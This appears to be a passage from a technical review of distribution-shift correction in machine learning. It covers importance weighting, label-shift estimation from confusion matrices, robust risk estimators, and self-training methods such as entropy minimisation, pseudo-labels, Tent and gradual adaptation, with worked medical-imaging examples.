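The case for weighting depends on the model being unable to fit every training example, but a large neural network often can. Once all the training losses are close to zero, their weighted average is close to zero whatever the weights are, so minimising it no longer favours the examples with larger weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of that effect had disappeared. When each model's label was a majority vote over nine training runs, on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image.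 Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

The usual log loss explains much of this. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a margin $z$, the loss is roughly $e^{-z}$. A weight of 50 multiplies that loss by 50, which the network can offset by raising the margin by $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed difference matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, training ends at the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, regardless of the weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and duplicates don't change which boundary has the widest gap.

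Some common training choices restore part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights kept some influence under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so limits the margins, and under batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help. Stopping early also preserves some of the effect. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for only three or four passes over the data, while its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. But the strength of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, neither of which is related to how the target differs from the source.

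*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) changes the loss. If the loss falls like $1/z$ for large margins $z$, an example with weight 50 needs a margin about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times as large as an example with weight 1, and this ratio stays the same as the margins grow. In image tests where the networks fitted all their training data, the weighted version of this loss beat the weighted log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. The paper's theory also supports weights more extreme than the importance weights. If one class is 10 times rarer than the other in the source but equally common in the target, the theory gives the rare class a relative weight of about $10^3$, instead of the importance weight of 10. Training with such weights can produce a better classifier, but the weighted loss is no longer an unbiased estimate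 of the target risk.

Byrd and Lipton found that discarding examples, unlike weighting them, clearly changed a network's predictions. Wang and colleagues found that discarding examples from over-represented groups was a strong baseline. Discarding examples changes which points the network has to fit, but it throws away labels.

### Recovering label frequencies from a classifier's mistakes

Under label shift, each source example's weight depends on its label: $w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. The denominator can be estimated by counting source labels, but the numerator, the frequency of each label in the target, can't be counted because the target data is unlabelled.

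Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, begin with a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The classifier makes mistakes, so 5% is not the true rate, but the mistakes follow a known pattern. Under label shift, sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, so the classifier detects the same share of sick patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones.

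The frequency of each prediction $\hat y$ in the target is therefore

$$p_T(\hat y) = \sum_y p_S(\hat y\mid y)\,p_T(y).$$

The classifier's predictions on unlabelled target inputs give the left-hand side. Labelled source examples held out from training give $p_S(\hat y\mid y)$, the classifier's confusion matrix. With $k$ classes, this makes $k$ linear equations in $k$ unknown label frequencies. Lipton and colleagues call the method *black-box shift estimation* because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They note that epidemiologists had used the same estimator since the 1960s.

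Suppose a tumour classifier detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of normal slides. Tumours make up 10% of the source slides, and the classifier flags 34% of the target slides. If $\pi$ is the share of tumours in the target,

$$0.34 = 0.90\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.34-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.30.$$

Tumours have become three times as common, so each tumour slide from the source gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and each normal slide gets 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. The developer can retrain the classifier with these weights.

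When Byrd and Lipton trained large networks with examples weighted by class, the benefit for label shift appeared early in training and then faded. Another option is to adjust the network's outputs without retraining it. A slide with a 25% chance of being a tumour in the source has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the class weights, 3/0.78, gives a chance of about 56% in the target. The adjustment works only if the original probabilities were accurate.

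Black-box shift estimation requires every target label to occur in the source and the classifier's confusion matrix to be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier flags tumours and normal slides at different rates. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but a weak one makes the estimate noisy. If it flags 55% of tumours and 45% of normal slides, the calculation divides by the difference, 0.10, so a two-point sampling error in the share of flagged slides becomes a 20-point error in prevalence. For the better classifier, with a difference of 0.80, the prevalence error would be 2.5 points.

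Label-shift weights don't become harder to estimate as the number of input dimensions grows, unlike the input weights used for covariate shift. In *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020) proved that, for two classes and under some smoothness conditions, no method that uses unlabelled target data can improve faster than this reweighting as the samples grow. In their analysis, the target inputs are used only to estimate how common each label is. Relatively few are needed for this, and further improvement then requires more labelled source examples.

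### Maximum-likelihood correction

Counting flagged slides treats a slide with a 51% chance of being a tumour the same as one with a 99% chance. Maximum-likelihood methods use the full probabilities and look for the label frequencies that make the observed target inputs most likely. One standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the source label frequencies.
2. Adjust the classifier's probabilities for each target input to match the current frequencies.
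3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target inputs, take the result as the new frequencies, and return to step 2.

At the source frequencies, a flagged slide in the example has a 50% chance of showing a tumour and an unflagged one has 1.2%. The estimated prevalence starts at 10% and rises to 17.8%, 24.0% and 27.4% before settling at 30%, the same answer as before.

The two methods can give different estimates if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the classifier assigns flagged slides an 80% chance when the correct figure is 50%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then about 36%. Black-box shift estimation still gives 30%, because it uses error rates measured on labelled data instead of the classifier's probabilities.

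Chow's thesis places confusion-matrix and maximum-likelihood methods in one family and constructs an estimator whose error has the smallest variance in that family for large samples. In experiments, this estimator matched and often beat existing methods, especially when unlabelled target examples far outnumbered labelled source examples.

### Label frequencies that drift

In many applications the label frequencies keep changing. The share of pneumonia patients rises and falls with the season, so a developer may want a new risk estimate for each day's batch of scans. Under label shift, the risk at time $t$ is

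$$R_t(\theta) = \sum_y p_t(y)\,R_y(\theta),$$

where $R_y(\theta)$ is the average loss on examples with label $y$, which the source data supply. If a classifier misses 20% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of normal slides, its error rate is 6.5% when tumours make up 10% of slides, 9.5% at 30% and 12.5% at 50%. Only $p_t(y)$ has to come from the new batch, and black-box shift estimation can provide it.

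A daily batch may be small, so its prevalence estimate can be far off. But the estimate depends linearly on the share of flagged slides, so the daily errors cancel on average. In the earlier example, days with 26% and 42% flagged give prevalence estimates of 20% and 40%, whose average is the correct 30%. The risk estimate is then also unbiased, as long as the confusion matrix is exact, and a developer can update the classifier a little each day to reduce the estimated risk. A day with only 6% flagged gives a prevalence estimate of −5%. Rounding such values up to zero makes them plausible but introduces a bias.

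*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses this risk estimate for models on many separate devices, such as phones, each with its own drift. The devices share some of the model's layers but not their raw data. The method compares successive batches on each device and makes a larger update if the average prediction or the average internal representation has changed a lot. It outperformed earlier methods on image and text benchmarks, including tests in which the inputs for each label also changed. The risk estimate is not guaranteed to be correct when those inputs change, because it takes the loss for each label from the original data.

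### Using the wrong correction

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) compares the two assumptions for a problem with two labels, using the log-odds of a label given an input. The target log-odds minus the source log-odds is zero for every input under covariate shift, and the same constant for every input under label shift. In the tumour example, the constant is $\ln(3/0.78) \approx 1.35$.

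A developer who assumes the wrong kind of shift gets a wrong risk estimate. Suppose the only recorded feature of each slide is whether the classifier flagged it, and the share of flagged slides rises from 18% in the source to 34% in the target. In the source, half of the flagged slides and 1.2% of the unflagged ones were tumours. Under covariate shift, those proportions still hold in the target, so the classifier is wrong on half of the flagged slides and 1.2% of the rest, or 17.8% overall. Under label shift, the classifier still errs on 10% of tumours and 10% of normal slides, so its error rate is 10%.

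| What really changed | True error rate | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each input occurs | 17.8% | 17.8% | 10% |
| How often each label occurs | 10% | 17.8% | 10% |

The label-shift correction's error is more dangerous here, because it gives an estimate of 10% when the true rate is 17.8%. It would also triple the weight of tumours in training, although their real share rose only from 10% to 17.8%. The covariate-shift correction instead underestimates the rise in tumours. If the classifier flagged 95% of target slides, the estimated prevalence would be 106%, which would rule out label shift.

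Cheng and colleagues propose a model for cases where neither assumption fits. It splits the input into group features, such as age, and other features, such as symptoms. The mix of ages, the disease rate and the relation between them may all differ between hospitals, as long as patients of the same age and disease status show the same symptoms at each. Label shift is a special case, and so is covariate shift if only the mix of ages changes. The method can separate these possibilities only if symptoms carry information about the disease beyond what age provides. It also assumes a particular mathematical form for the change, and the developer must choose which features define the groups.

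### Estimators that tolerate errors in the weights

Importance weighting has no protection against bad weights. One remedy is to add a second model, $m(x)$, that predicts the classifier's loss on each input. The developer trains it on labelled source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. Weighted source examples then correct its mistakes:

$$\hat R_T = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j} m(x_j^T) + \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} w(x_i^S)\,\big[\ell_i - m(x_i^S)\big].$$

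In the example with younger and older patients, the true target risk is 12.5%. Suppose the weights are right, but the loss model wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for everyone. The first term is 10% and the correction adds 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate is exact. If the loss model is right but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the first term is already 12.5% and the correction averages zero. The estimate fails only if both the loss model and the weights are wrong. For example, with a flat 10% prediction and all weights equal to 1, it equals the source error rate of 6.5%.

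Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, use some labelled target data to develop estimators with this kind of protection for several types of shift. The protection covers errors in the two models but not a wrong assumption about the type of shift. If that assumption is wrong and the source and target only partly overlap, the estimate can move arbitrarily far from the truth as the sample grows. The researchers can use the target labels to test the assumption, which a developer without target labels cannot do in the same way.

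### Missing source labels

The source labels may be incomplete. A hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders the test, and doctors do not order tests at random. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this with a second weight. Suppose the source hospital tests one in four young patients with mild symptoms, and such patients are twice as common in the target. Each tested patient then counts 4 × 2 = 8 times. They also combine the two weights with a loss model like the one above. On records from intensive care units, their estimate was closer to the true target risk than estimates from methods that corrected for only the missing labels or only the shift.

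The method works only if doctors' choice of whom to test is effectively random among patients with the same recorded features. If doctors also responded to something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked, the tested patients do not represent the untested ones. The available data cannot show whether this has happened.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace individual labels with two sets of source examples that have different, known proportions of positives. Suppose set A is 80% positive and set B is 20% positive. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the average losses on each set when every example is scored as if it were positive, the average loss on the actual positives is $(4L_A - L_B)/3$, because the contributions from the negatives cancel. A similar formula gives the loss on negatives, and both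 formulas can include importance weights.

The method also needs two small sets from the target with known class proportions. These proportions replace an assumption about the type of shift, so the method works even when the relation between input and label has changed. A hospital might have such figures for two of its wards, but a developer who has only unlabelled target scans does not.

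## What happens when the classifier's own predictions serve as the missing labels?

Reweighting draws only on labels that people have supplied. A classifier also produces labels of its own whenever it reads a target input, and a developer can use these in place of the missing ones. Most classifiers give a probability for each possible label, so one can calculate the average loss the classifier would have if the true labels occurred with exactly those probabilities:

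$$\hat R_T(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y).$$

With a loss of 1 per mistake, this is the calculation that gave 12 expected errors in the earlier example of 100 scans. With the log loss, $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the inner sum becomes

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is the *entropy* of the prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty. With two labels it is 0 when the classifier is certain and about 0.69 when it gives each label 50%. A 95% prediction has an entropy of 0.20 and a 60% prediction 0.67. If the classifier is calibrated on the target, its average entropy equals its true log loss. Entropy minimisation is therefore training on a predicted risk, in which the classifier supplies both the answers and the labels that grade them.

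### Three training signals from one prediction

Suppose a classifier gives each scan a score $z$ and converts it into a probability of tumour, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It predicts "tumour" when the score is positive. If $q$ is the label (1 for tumour, 0 for normal, or a fraction in between), the slope of the log loss with respect to the score is $p - q$, and training moves the score in the opposite direction. Three substitutes for $q$ are common when the true label is missing.

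- A hard pseudo-label rounds $p$ to 0 or 1, so the slope is $p - \text{round}(p)$.
- A frozen copy of the classifier supplies its old probability, so the slope is $p - p_{\text{old}}$.
- Entropy sets $q = p$ and lets $q$ change along with $p$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, and $p$ changes with the score at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the slope is $-z\,p(1-p)$.

Since $p - q$ is zero when $q = p$, the entropy gradient comes entirely from the label changing with the prediction. Training raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, whether or not the predictions are correct.

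Suppose a classifier gives two scans a 60% chance of tumour, a score of 0.405, but only the first shows a tumour and the second is normal. With true labels, the slope of the loss would be −0.4 for the first scan and +0.6 for the second. The table shows the scores after one step of size 1 with each substitute for the true labels.

| Training signal | Slope | New chance of tumour | True log loss on the tumour | True log loss on the normal scan |
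|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Entropy | −0.10 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Hard pseudo-label | −0.40 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Frozen copy | 0 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Entropy and hard pseudo-labels push predictions in the same direction but with different strength. Hard pseudo-labels push most strongly on predictions just above or below 50%. The push from entropy is zero at 50%, strongest at about 82%, and fades as confidence approaches 100%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a method that replaces the log loss with a likelihood ratio, so that highly confident predictions still produce a training signal.

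If a frozen copy of the classifier supplies the labels, training changes nothing, because the classifier already matches the copy's probabilities. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, make a similar point about hard labels. If training only minimises the number of mistakes, self-training has no effect, because the existing rule already matches every label it produced. For training to have an effect, something else must differ between the old classifier and the new one. The new one might receive a noisy or altered version of each input, or belong to a different class of models that cannot reproduce the old answers exactly. The developer might also retrain from scratch on only some of the examples, and the new classifier may then give different answers on the rest.

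### How a wrong answer can change

Minimising entropy pushes every score away from zero, but it can still correct a mistake because the scores depend on shared parameters. Suppose there are ten scans, and training can only add the same number to every score. The five tumour scans each have a score of 4. Four of the five normal scans have a score of −1, and the fifth has a score of 0.3, so the classifier wrongly calls it a tumour.

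The four correctly classified normal scans each pull the shared number down by 0.197, or 0.79 in total. The tumours each pull it up by only 0.071, or 0.35 in total, because the classifier is already nearly certain about them. The misclassified scan pulls it up by 0.07, which is the wrong direction, but the similar normal scans outweigh it. The net pull is 0.36 downwards, so a step of size 1 takes the misclassified scan from 0.3 to −0.06, and the classifier now classifies it as normal. If most of the doubtful scans had been misclassified, the same process could have made correct predictions wrong.

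### The low-density assumption

In that example the boundary moved out of a group of similar scans and into the gap beside it. Entropy minimisation tends to move the boundary this way if the classifier's probabilities change smoothly between inputs. The probabilities have to pass through 50% somewhere between "normal" and "tumour", and every example near that point adds to the entropy, so the total is lowest when few examples lie there.

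All the methods in this section assume that class boundaries lie where examples are sparse. Chapelle and colleagues' book calls this *low-density separation* and treats it as equivalent to the cluster assumption, that examples in the same cluster usually share a label, though one class may have several clusters. In the book's example of telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, a shape exactly on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

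The bell curves discussed earlier show that this bet can fail. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) uses unlabelled data without making it. To estimate the loss on normal scans without labelled normal scans, one can score every unlabelled scan as if it were normal and then subtract the tumours' contribution. That contribution can be estimated from labelled tumours if their share of the data is known. The paper combines several such formulas to make the risk estimate less noisy. This works when the unlabelled scans contain the same kinds of tumour and normal tissue as the labelled ones. It would also work under label shift if the developer knew how common tumours were in the target, but not if the scans themselves looked different.

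### Transductive support vector machines

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In the transductive version, which Vladimir Vapnik proposed, the unlabelled test examples count towards the margin too. The method looks for the labels and the boundary that together give the widest margin. In the usual form, which tolerates some violations, the penalty for an unlabelled example with score $z$ under its best label is

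$$\max(0,\;1-|z|).$$

The penalty falls as the score moves away from zero in either direction, as entropy does, but stops at 1 or −1.

In *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (1999) applied this to sorting documents by topic. He later explained, in a chapter of Chapelle and colleagues' book, why text suits the method. Two documents on the same topic may share no informative words, but a third can share words with both and so link them into a cluster. Joachims tested the method on a collection of Reuters news stories with 3,299 test documents. It helped most when there were few labelled documents. With only 17, its advantage grew as the test set got larger. On other tasks, other researchers found large gains in recognising certain gene sequences but a significant loss in predicting the functions of proteins.

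Finding the best combination of labels is very hard, and exact methods could handle fewer than 100 test examples. Joachims's algorithm starts with the labels from an ordinary support vector machine and swaps one positive and one negative label at a time whenever this improves the objective. It gives the unlabelled examples little weight at first and gradually increases it. The algorithm can handle up to 100,000 test examples, but it may not find the best labels.

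### Entropy as a training term

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, extended the idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities. They showed that unlabelled examples have no effect on ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The probability that an unlabelled scan has some label is 1 whatever the parameters are, so each such scan adds log 1, or zero, to the log-likelihood. They therefore added the assumption that the classes overlap little, and measured overlap by entropy. Their objective has the general form introduced earlier. It is the total log loss on the labelled examples plus $\lambda$ times the total entropy on the unlabelled ones. They noted that an existing form of self-training amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1. Making $\lambda$ adjustable lets a developer reduce the influence of the unlabelled data.

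In simulations with two bell-shaped classes and 50 features, their method averaged 14.1% error, compared with 14.9% for training on only the labelled examples and 10.4% for training with every label known. Unlabelled examples helped most when the classes were well separated. In another simulation, the low-density assumption was false because the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. The method still did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out labelled examples, chose values of $\lambda$ close to zero. When the target distribution is shifted, cross-validation on source data could choose a large $\lambda$ because the assumption holds on the source, even if it fails on the target.

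Grandvalet and Bengio also warned that the classifier must be smooth. A very flexible one can make fully confident predictions at every observed example and switch abruptly between them, which brings the measured entropy to zero wherever the boundary lies, so they added a penalty to prevent this. In their chapter of the 2006 book, they proved that if a straight boundary can separate the labelled examples, the minimum-entropy linear classifier approaches the one with the widest margin over labelled and unlabelled examples together as the limit on the size of the weights is relaxed. In that case, entropy minimisation and the transductive support vector machine lead to the same boundary.

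### Pseudo-labels and consistency training

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought hard labels to deep neural networks. The network trains on labelled and unlabelled examples at the same time, treating its most probable class for each unlabelled example as the true label. Lee describes this as equivalent in effect to entropy minimisation. Both methods push each score in the same direction, but the slopes above show that they give the most weight to different examples. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) calls Lee's paper the first use of the technique in deep learning for computer vision and describes most later semi-supervised variants as improvements on it.

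Consistency training adds a second source of information, a set of changes to an input that should not affect its label. For example, a slide of normal tissue still shows normal tissue after it is rotated or slightly cropped, so the network should give the same answer. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, the network learns to match a consensus of its own predictions from different passes through the data, with the inputs altered differently each time. The consensus is likely to be more accurate than the latest prediction alone.

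FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines consistency with hard pseudo-labels:

1. Alter an unlabelled image slightly, for example by flipping or shifting it, and record the network's prediction.
2. Discard the image for this step unless the confidence is above a threshold, such as 95%.
3. Alter the original image much more strongly, and train the network to give the recorded label.

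Suppose the network is 97% confident in a label on the slightly altered image and 70% confident in the same label on the strongly altered one. The slope is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30. Training on the slightly altered image would give 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, a signal one tenth as strong. The strong alteration therefore lets the developer use only confident labels and still get a substantial training signal.

The developer has to use knowledge of the task to choose the alterations well. Changing the colours of a slide is reasonable if the hospitals differ only in their stains, but if colour helps to identify diseased tissue, the same alteration trains the network to ignore useful evidence.

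### Tent

The methods so far use labelled and unlabelled examples together. Tent, the test-time method of Wang and colleagues, uses only the entropy term. Minimising the entropy of a single prediction without constraints would simply give all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent avoids this by adjusting a small set of shared parameters on whole batches of inputs.

Those parameters belong to the network's normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ from an internal signal $s$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

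$$s' = \gamma\,\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Before starting, Tent discards the means and standard deviations from the source data and freezes everything except the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. It then repeats three steps for each batch:

1. Calculate new means and standard deviations from the batch.
2. Predict the labels and compute the average entropy.
3. Take one gradient step on the scales and shifts, which affects the next batch.

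On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the unadapted network had a 40.8% error rate at the highest severity. Recalculating only the means and standard deviations lowered it to 17.3%, and Tent lowered it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from step 1, which uses no predicted labels. On a version with 100 classes, the error rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%, in the same order. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

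Later methods alter the entropy term or choose which inputs to use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes MEMO, which makes several altered copies of one test image and minimises the entropy of their average prediction. If the classifier gives a label 90% probability on one copy and 30% on another, the average is 60%, which has high entropy. Lowering that entropy tends to make the predictions agree, so MEMO can train for consistency using a single image. The survey also describes STAMP, which gives more weight to inputs whose predictions have low entropy.

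*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lowers the entropy of predictions on one group of inputs and raises it on another. In the first group, an input counts for more if its prediction is confident, changes when the image's content changes, and stays the same when the image is altered but its content is preserved. Raising entropy on the second group reverses the usual training signal and makes those predictions less confident.

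### Keeping predictions spread over the classes

A classifier that calls every scan normal with complete certainty has zero entropy. The low-density assumption does not rule out this solution, because a boundary beyond all the data lies in a very sparse region. Joachims found a similar problem with margins in text classification, where giving every test document the same label usually produces a wider margin than any other labelling. Joachims's algorithm therefore fixes the proportion of positive labels at a value supplied by the user or taken from the labelled data.

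Many neural-network methods add a term for the average prediction $\bar p$ over a batch of $n$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar p).$$

The first part is low when each prediction is confident, and the second lowers the total when the predictions vary across inputs. If a classifier labels every scan normal with full confidence, the expression equals 0. If it labels half of them tumours, still with full confidence, the expression equals −0.69, the lowest possible value with two classes. *TTAPS* (2022) applies this formula to a set of reference points in the network's internal representation to keep them from all ending up in one class. *EcoTTA* (2023) compares plain entropy minimisation with a version that adds a similar term to spread predictions across classes and with one that filters inputs by the entropy of their predictions.

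The spreading term brings in an assumption about how common each class is. If 10% of the new hospital's scans show tumours, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores −0.33, which ranks it below a classifier that confidently calls half the scans tumours. Fixing the proportion of tumours at its source value is also wrong if tumours have become more common. Under label shift, black-box shift estimation could supply the target proportion instead.

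### Matching the self-label to the training loss

Entropy follows from the log loss, but some classifiers are trained with other losses. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) first used true labels from corrupted images to search for the best adaptation loss. They represented the loss with a small neural network so that it could take almost any shape. For classifiers trained with the log loss, the learned loss was very close to entropy, with the scores first divided by a constant called the temperature. For classifiers trained with the squared loss, it was roughly the negative square of the scores.

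Their explanation starts from the fact that many losses have the form $f(h) - y\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of scores and $y$ is the label, written as a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

1. A large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, so the scores for each example nearly minimise the loss.
2. At the minimum the slope is zero, which means $\nabla f(h) = y$. The label can then be calculated from the scores alone.
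3. On a target input, use $\nabla f(h)$ as the label, which Goyal and colleagues call the *conjugate pseudo-label*. The loss becomes $f(h) - \nabla f(h)\cdot h$.

For the log loss, $\nabla f(h)$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and the result is their entropy. For the squared loss, $f(h) = \tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$, so the pseudo-label is $h$ itself and the result is $-\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert^2$. This form omits the term $\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2$, which is the same for every real label. If the term were included, the loss between $h$ and its own pseudo-label would always be zero, and training would do nothing.

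Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 assumes the classifier is still close to its best parameters on the target. In their tests, the conjugate label usually helped. A network trained on house numbers with PolyLoss, a variant of the log loss, had a 28.3% error rate on handwritten digits. Entropy minimisation lowered it to 14.3% and the conjugate label to 10.7%. For a squared-loss classifier on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 12.9% with the conjugate label and 13.2% with entropy minimisation. It was 31.8% when the scores were treated as if they came from log-loss training and the resulting probabilities were used as labels.

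Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, show why hard labels can work poorly with the squared loss. Suppose only the first of two features is informative, and a classifier starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. Training on a hard label of 1 moves the score towards 1 but not past it, so in a simple noise-free case the first weight settles at 1 while the second stays at 0.5. With the conjugate label, the first weight keeps growing, so the second matters less and less.

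The temperature made a large difference in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. On the corrupted images with 100 classes, plain entropy minimisation had an error rate of 41.2%, compared with 38.5% for MEMO. Tuning the temperature for both methods reduced the error to 36.1% for entropy minimisation and 37.4% for MEMO. With two labels, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 moves entropy minimisation's strongest training signal from predictions near 82% confidence to those near 99%, so training relies more on answers the classifier is already sure of. Goyal and colleagues chose the temperature using labelled images with other kinds of corruption. For shifts where they had no such images, they left it at 1, and they note that a developer with no labelled data would have to guess.

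## When does training on a model's own predictions correct its errors, and when does it entrench them?

In the earlier example with ten scans, entropy minimisation corrected one wrong prediction because the predictions for similar scans were correct. On real target data, the outcome depends on how the data have changed and how accurate the classifier is when training starts. Several theorems give conditions under which self-training lowers the true error, and experiments have shown what can happen when those conditions don't hold.

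### Adapting in small steps

Suppose a scanner's images get brighter as it ages. Normal scans start at a brightness of −1 and tumours at 1, with the classifier's boundary at 0, and every scan's brightness rises by 0.6 each month. After one month the two groups are at −0.4 and 1.6, so the old classifier still labels every scan correctly. Retraining on those labels can move the boundary to the new midpoint, 0.6, in time for the next month's shift. If the developer waits two months instead, the groups are at 0.2 and 2.2. The old classifier labels every scan a tumour, and retraining on those labels produces a classifier that does the same.

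Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. The developer has a set $S_t$ of unlabelled inputs from each stage between source and target, and fits a new classifier to the previous one's predictions at every stage. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022),

$$h_t = \arg\min_f \sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

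The theorem assumes that some linear classifier does well at each stage, that the share of each class stays constant, and that no example moves further in one step than the margin $\gamma$ that training tries to maintain. If the largest move is $\rho$, one step multiplies the loss by at most $2/(1-\rho/\gamma)$, apart from terms for sampling error and for the best loss achievable at that stage. An example on the correct side of the boundary with a full margin cannot cross it in one step, so most of the new pseudo-labels are right. Because some classifier fits the true labels well, training on these mostly correct pseudo-labels also gives a low loss.

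However, the errors compound, by a factor of 4 per step if each move is half the margin. With unlimited unlabelled data and a starting loss of 0.1%, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss is about 26% after three steps and uninformative after four. Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss doubles every two steps, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth.

Their experiments went much better than this worst case. One classified portraits of American high school seniors by gender. The source was 2,000 labelled photos from 1905 to 1935, the target was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, and 14,000 unlabelled photos covered the years between. Another used handwritten digits rotated by up to 5 degrees in the source and 55 to 60 degrees in the target.

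| Training | Accuracy on later portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the target alone | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 79% | 38% |
| Self-training stage by stage | 84% | 88% |

Retraining in small steps also requires regularisation. In the scanner example, the old boundary at 0 fits all of the first month's pseudo-labels, so retraining could leave it there, and the second month's normal scans would then fall on the wrong side of it. A penalty that favours wide margins moves the boundary to the midpoint between the classes. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, removing regularisation cut accuracy from 84% to 46%, and replacing hard pseudo-labels with probabilities cut it to 44%. More data did little to narrow the gap between regularised and unregularised training.

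The kind of gradual change matters too. Kumar and colleagues tried intermediate sets that mixed nearly upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as when adapting directly to the fully rotated digits, because the rotated images still differed from the nearly upright ones by about 55 degrees.

### Removing a spurious feature

Self-training can sometimes handle a large shift in one step. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied shifts in which a spurious feature is correlated with the label in the source data but unrelated to it in the target data. For example, the source hospital might have scanned most of its tumour patients on a machine that leaves a mark on the images, while at the new hospital the mark appears regardless of diagnosis. The probability of a tumour given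 the whole image then differs between the hospitals, so reweighting for covariate shift does not apply.

In the target distribution, the spurious feature adds random noise to each score. Chen and colleagues approximate the entropy of a prediction with score $z$ by $e^{-|z|}$. Suppose the informative features give a scan a score of 3 and the spurious one adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is then $(e^{-2}+e^{-4})/2 \approx 0.077$. Without the spurious feature it is $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$, so training reduces that feature's weight. If the informative score is 0 instead, the loss is 1 without the spurious feature and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ with it, so training increases the feature's weight.

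Confident scans must therefore affect the spurious weight more than doubtful ones do. The theorem guarantees this if the informative features separate the groups well, the groups have smooth distributions, and the source classifier is fairly accurate on the target and does not rely much on the spurious feature. Smoothness excludes a case in which most scans have scores so high that they barely affect training, while a few doubtful ones increase the spurious weight. Training then makes the classifier worse, even though the average entropy is low from the start.

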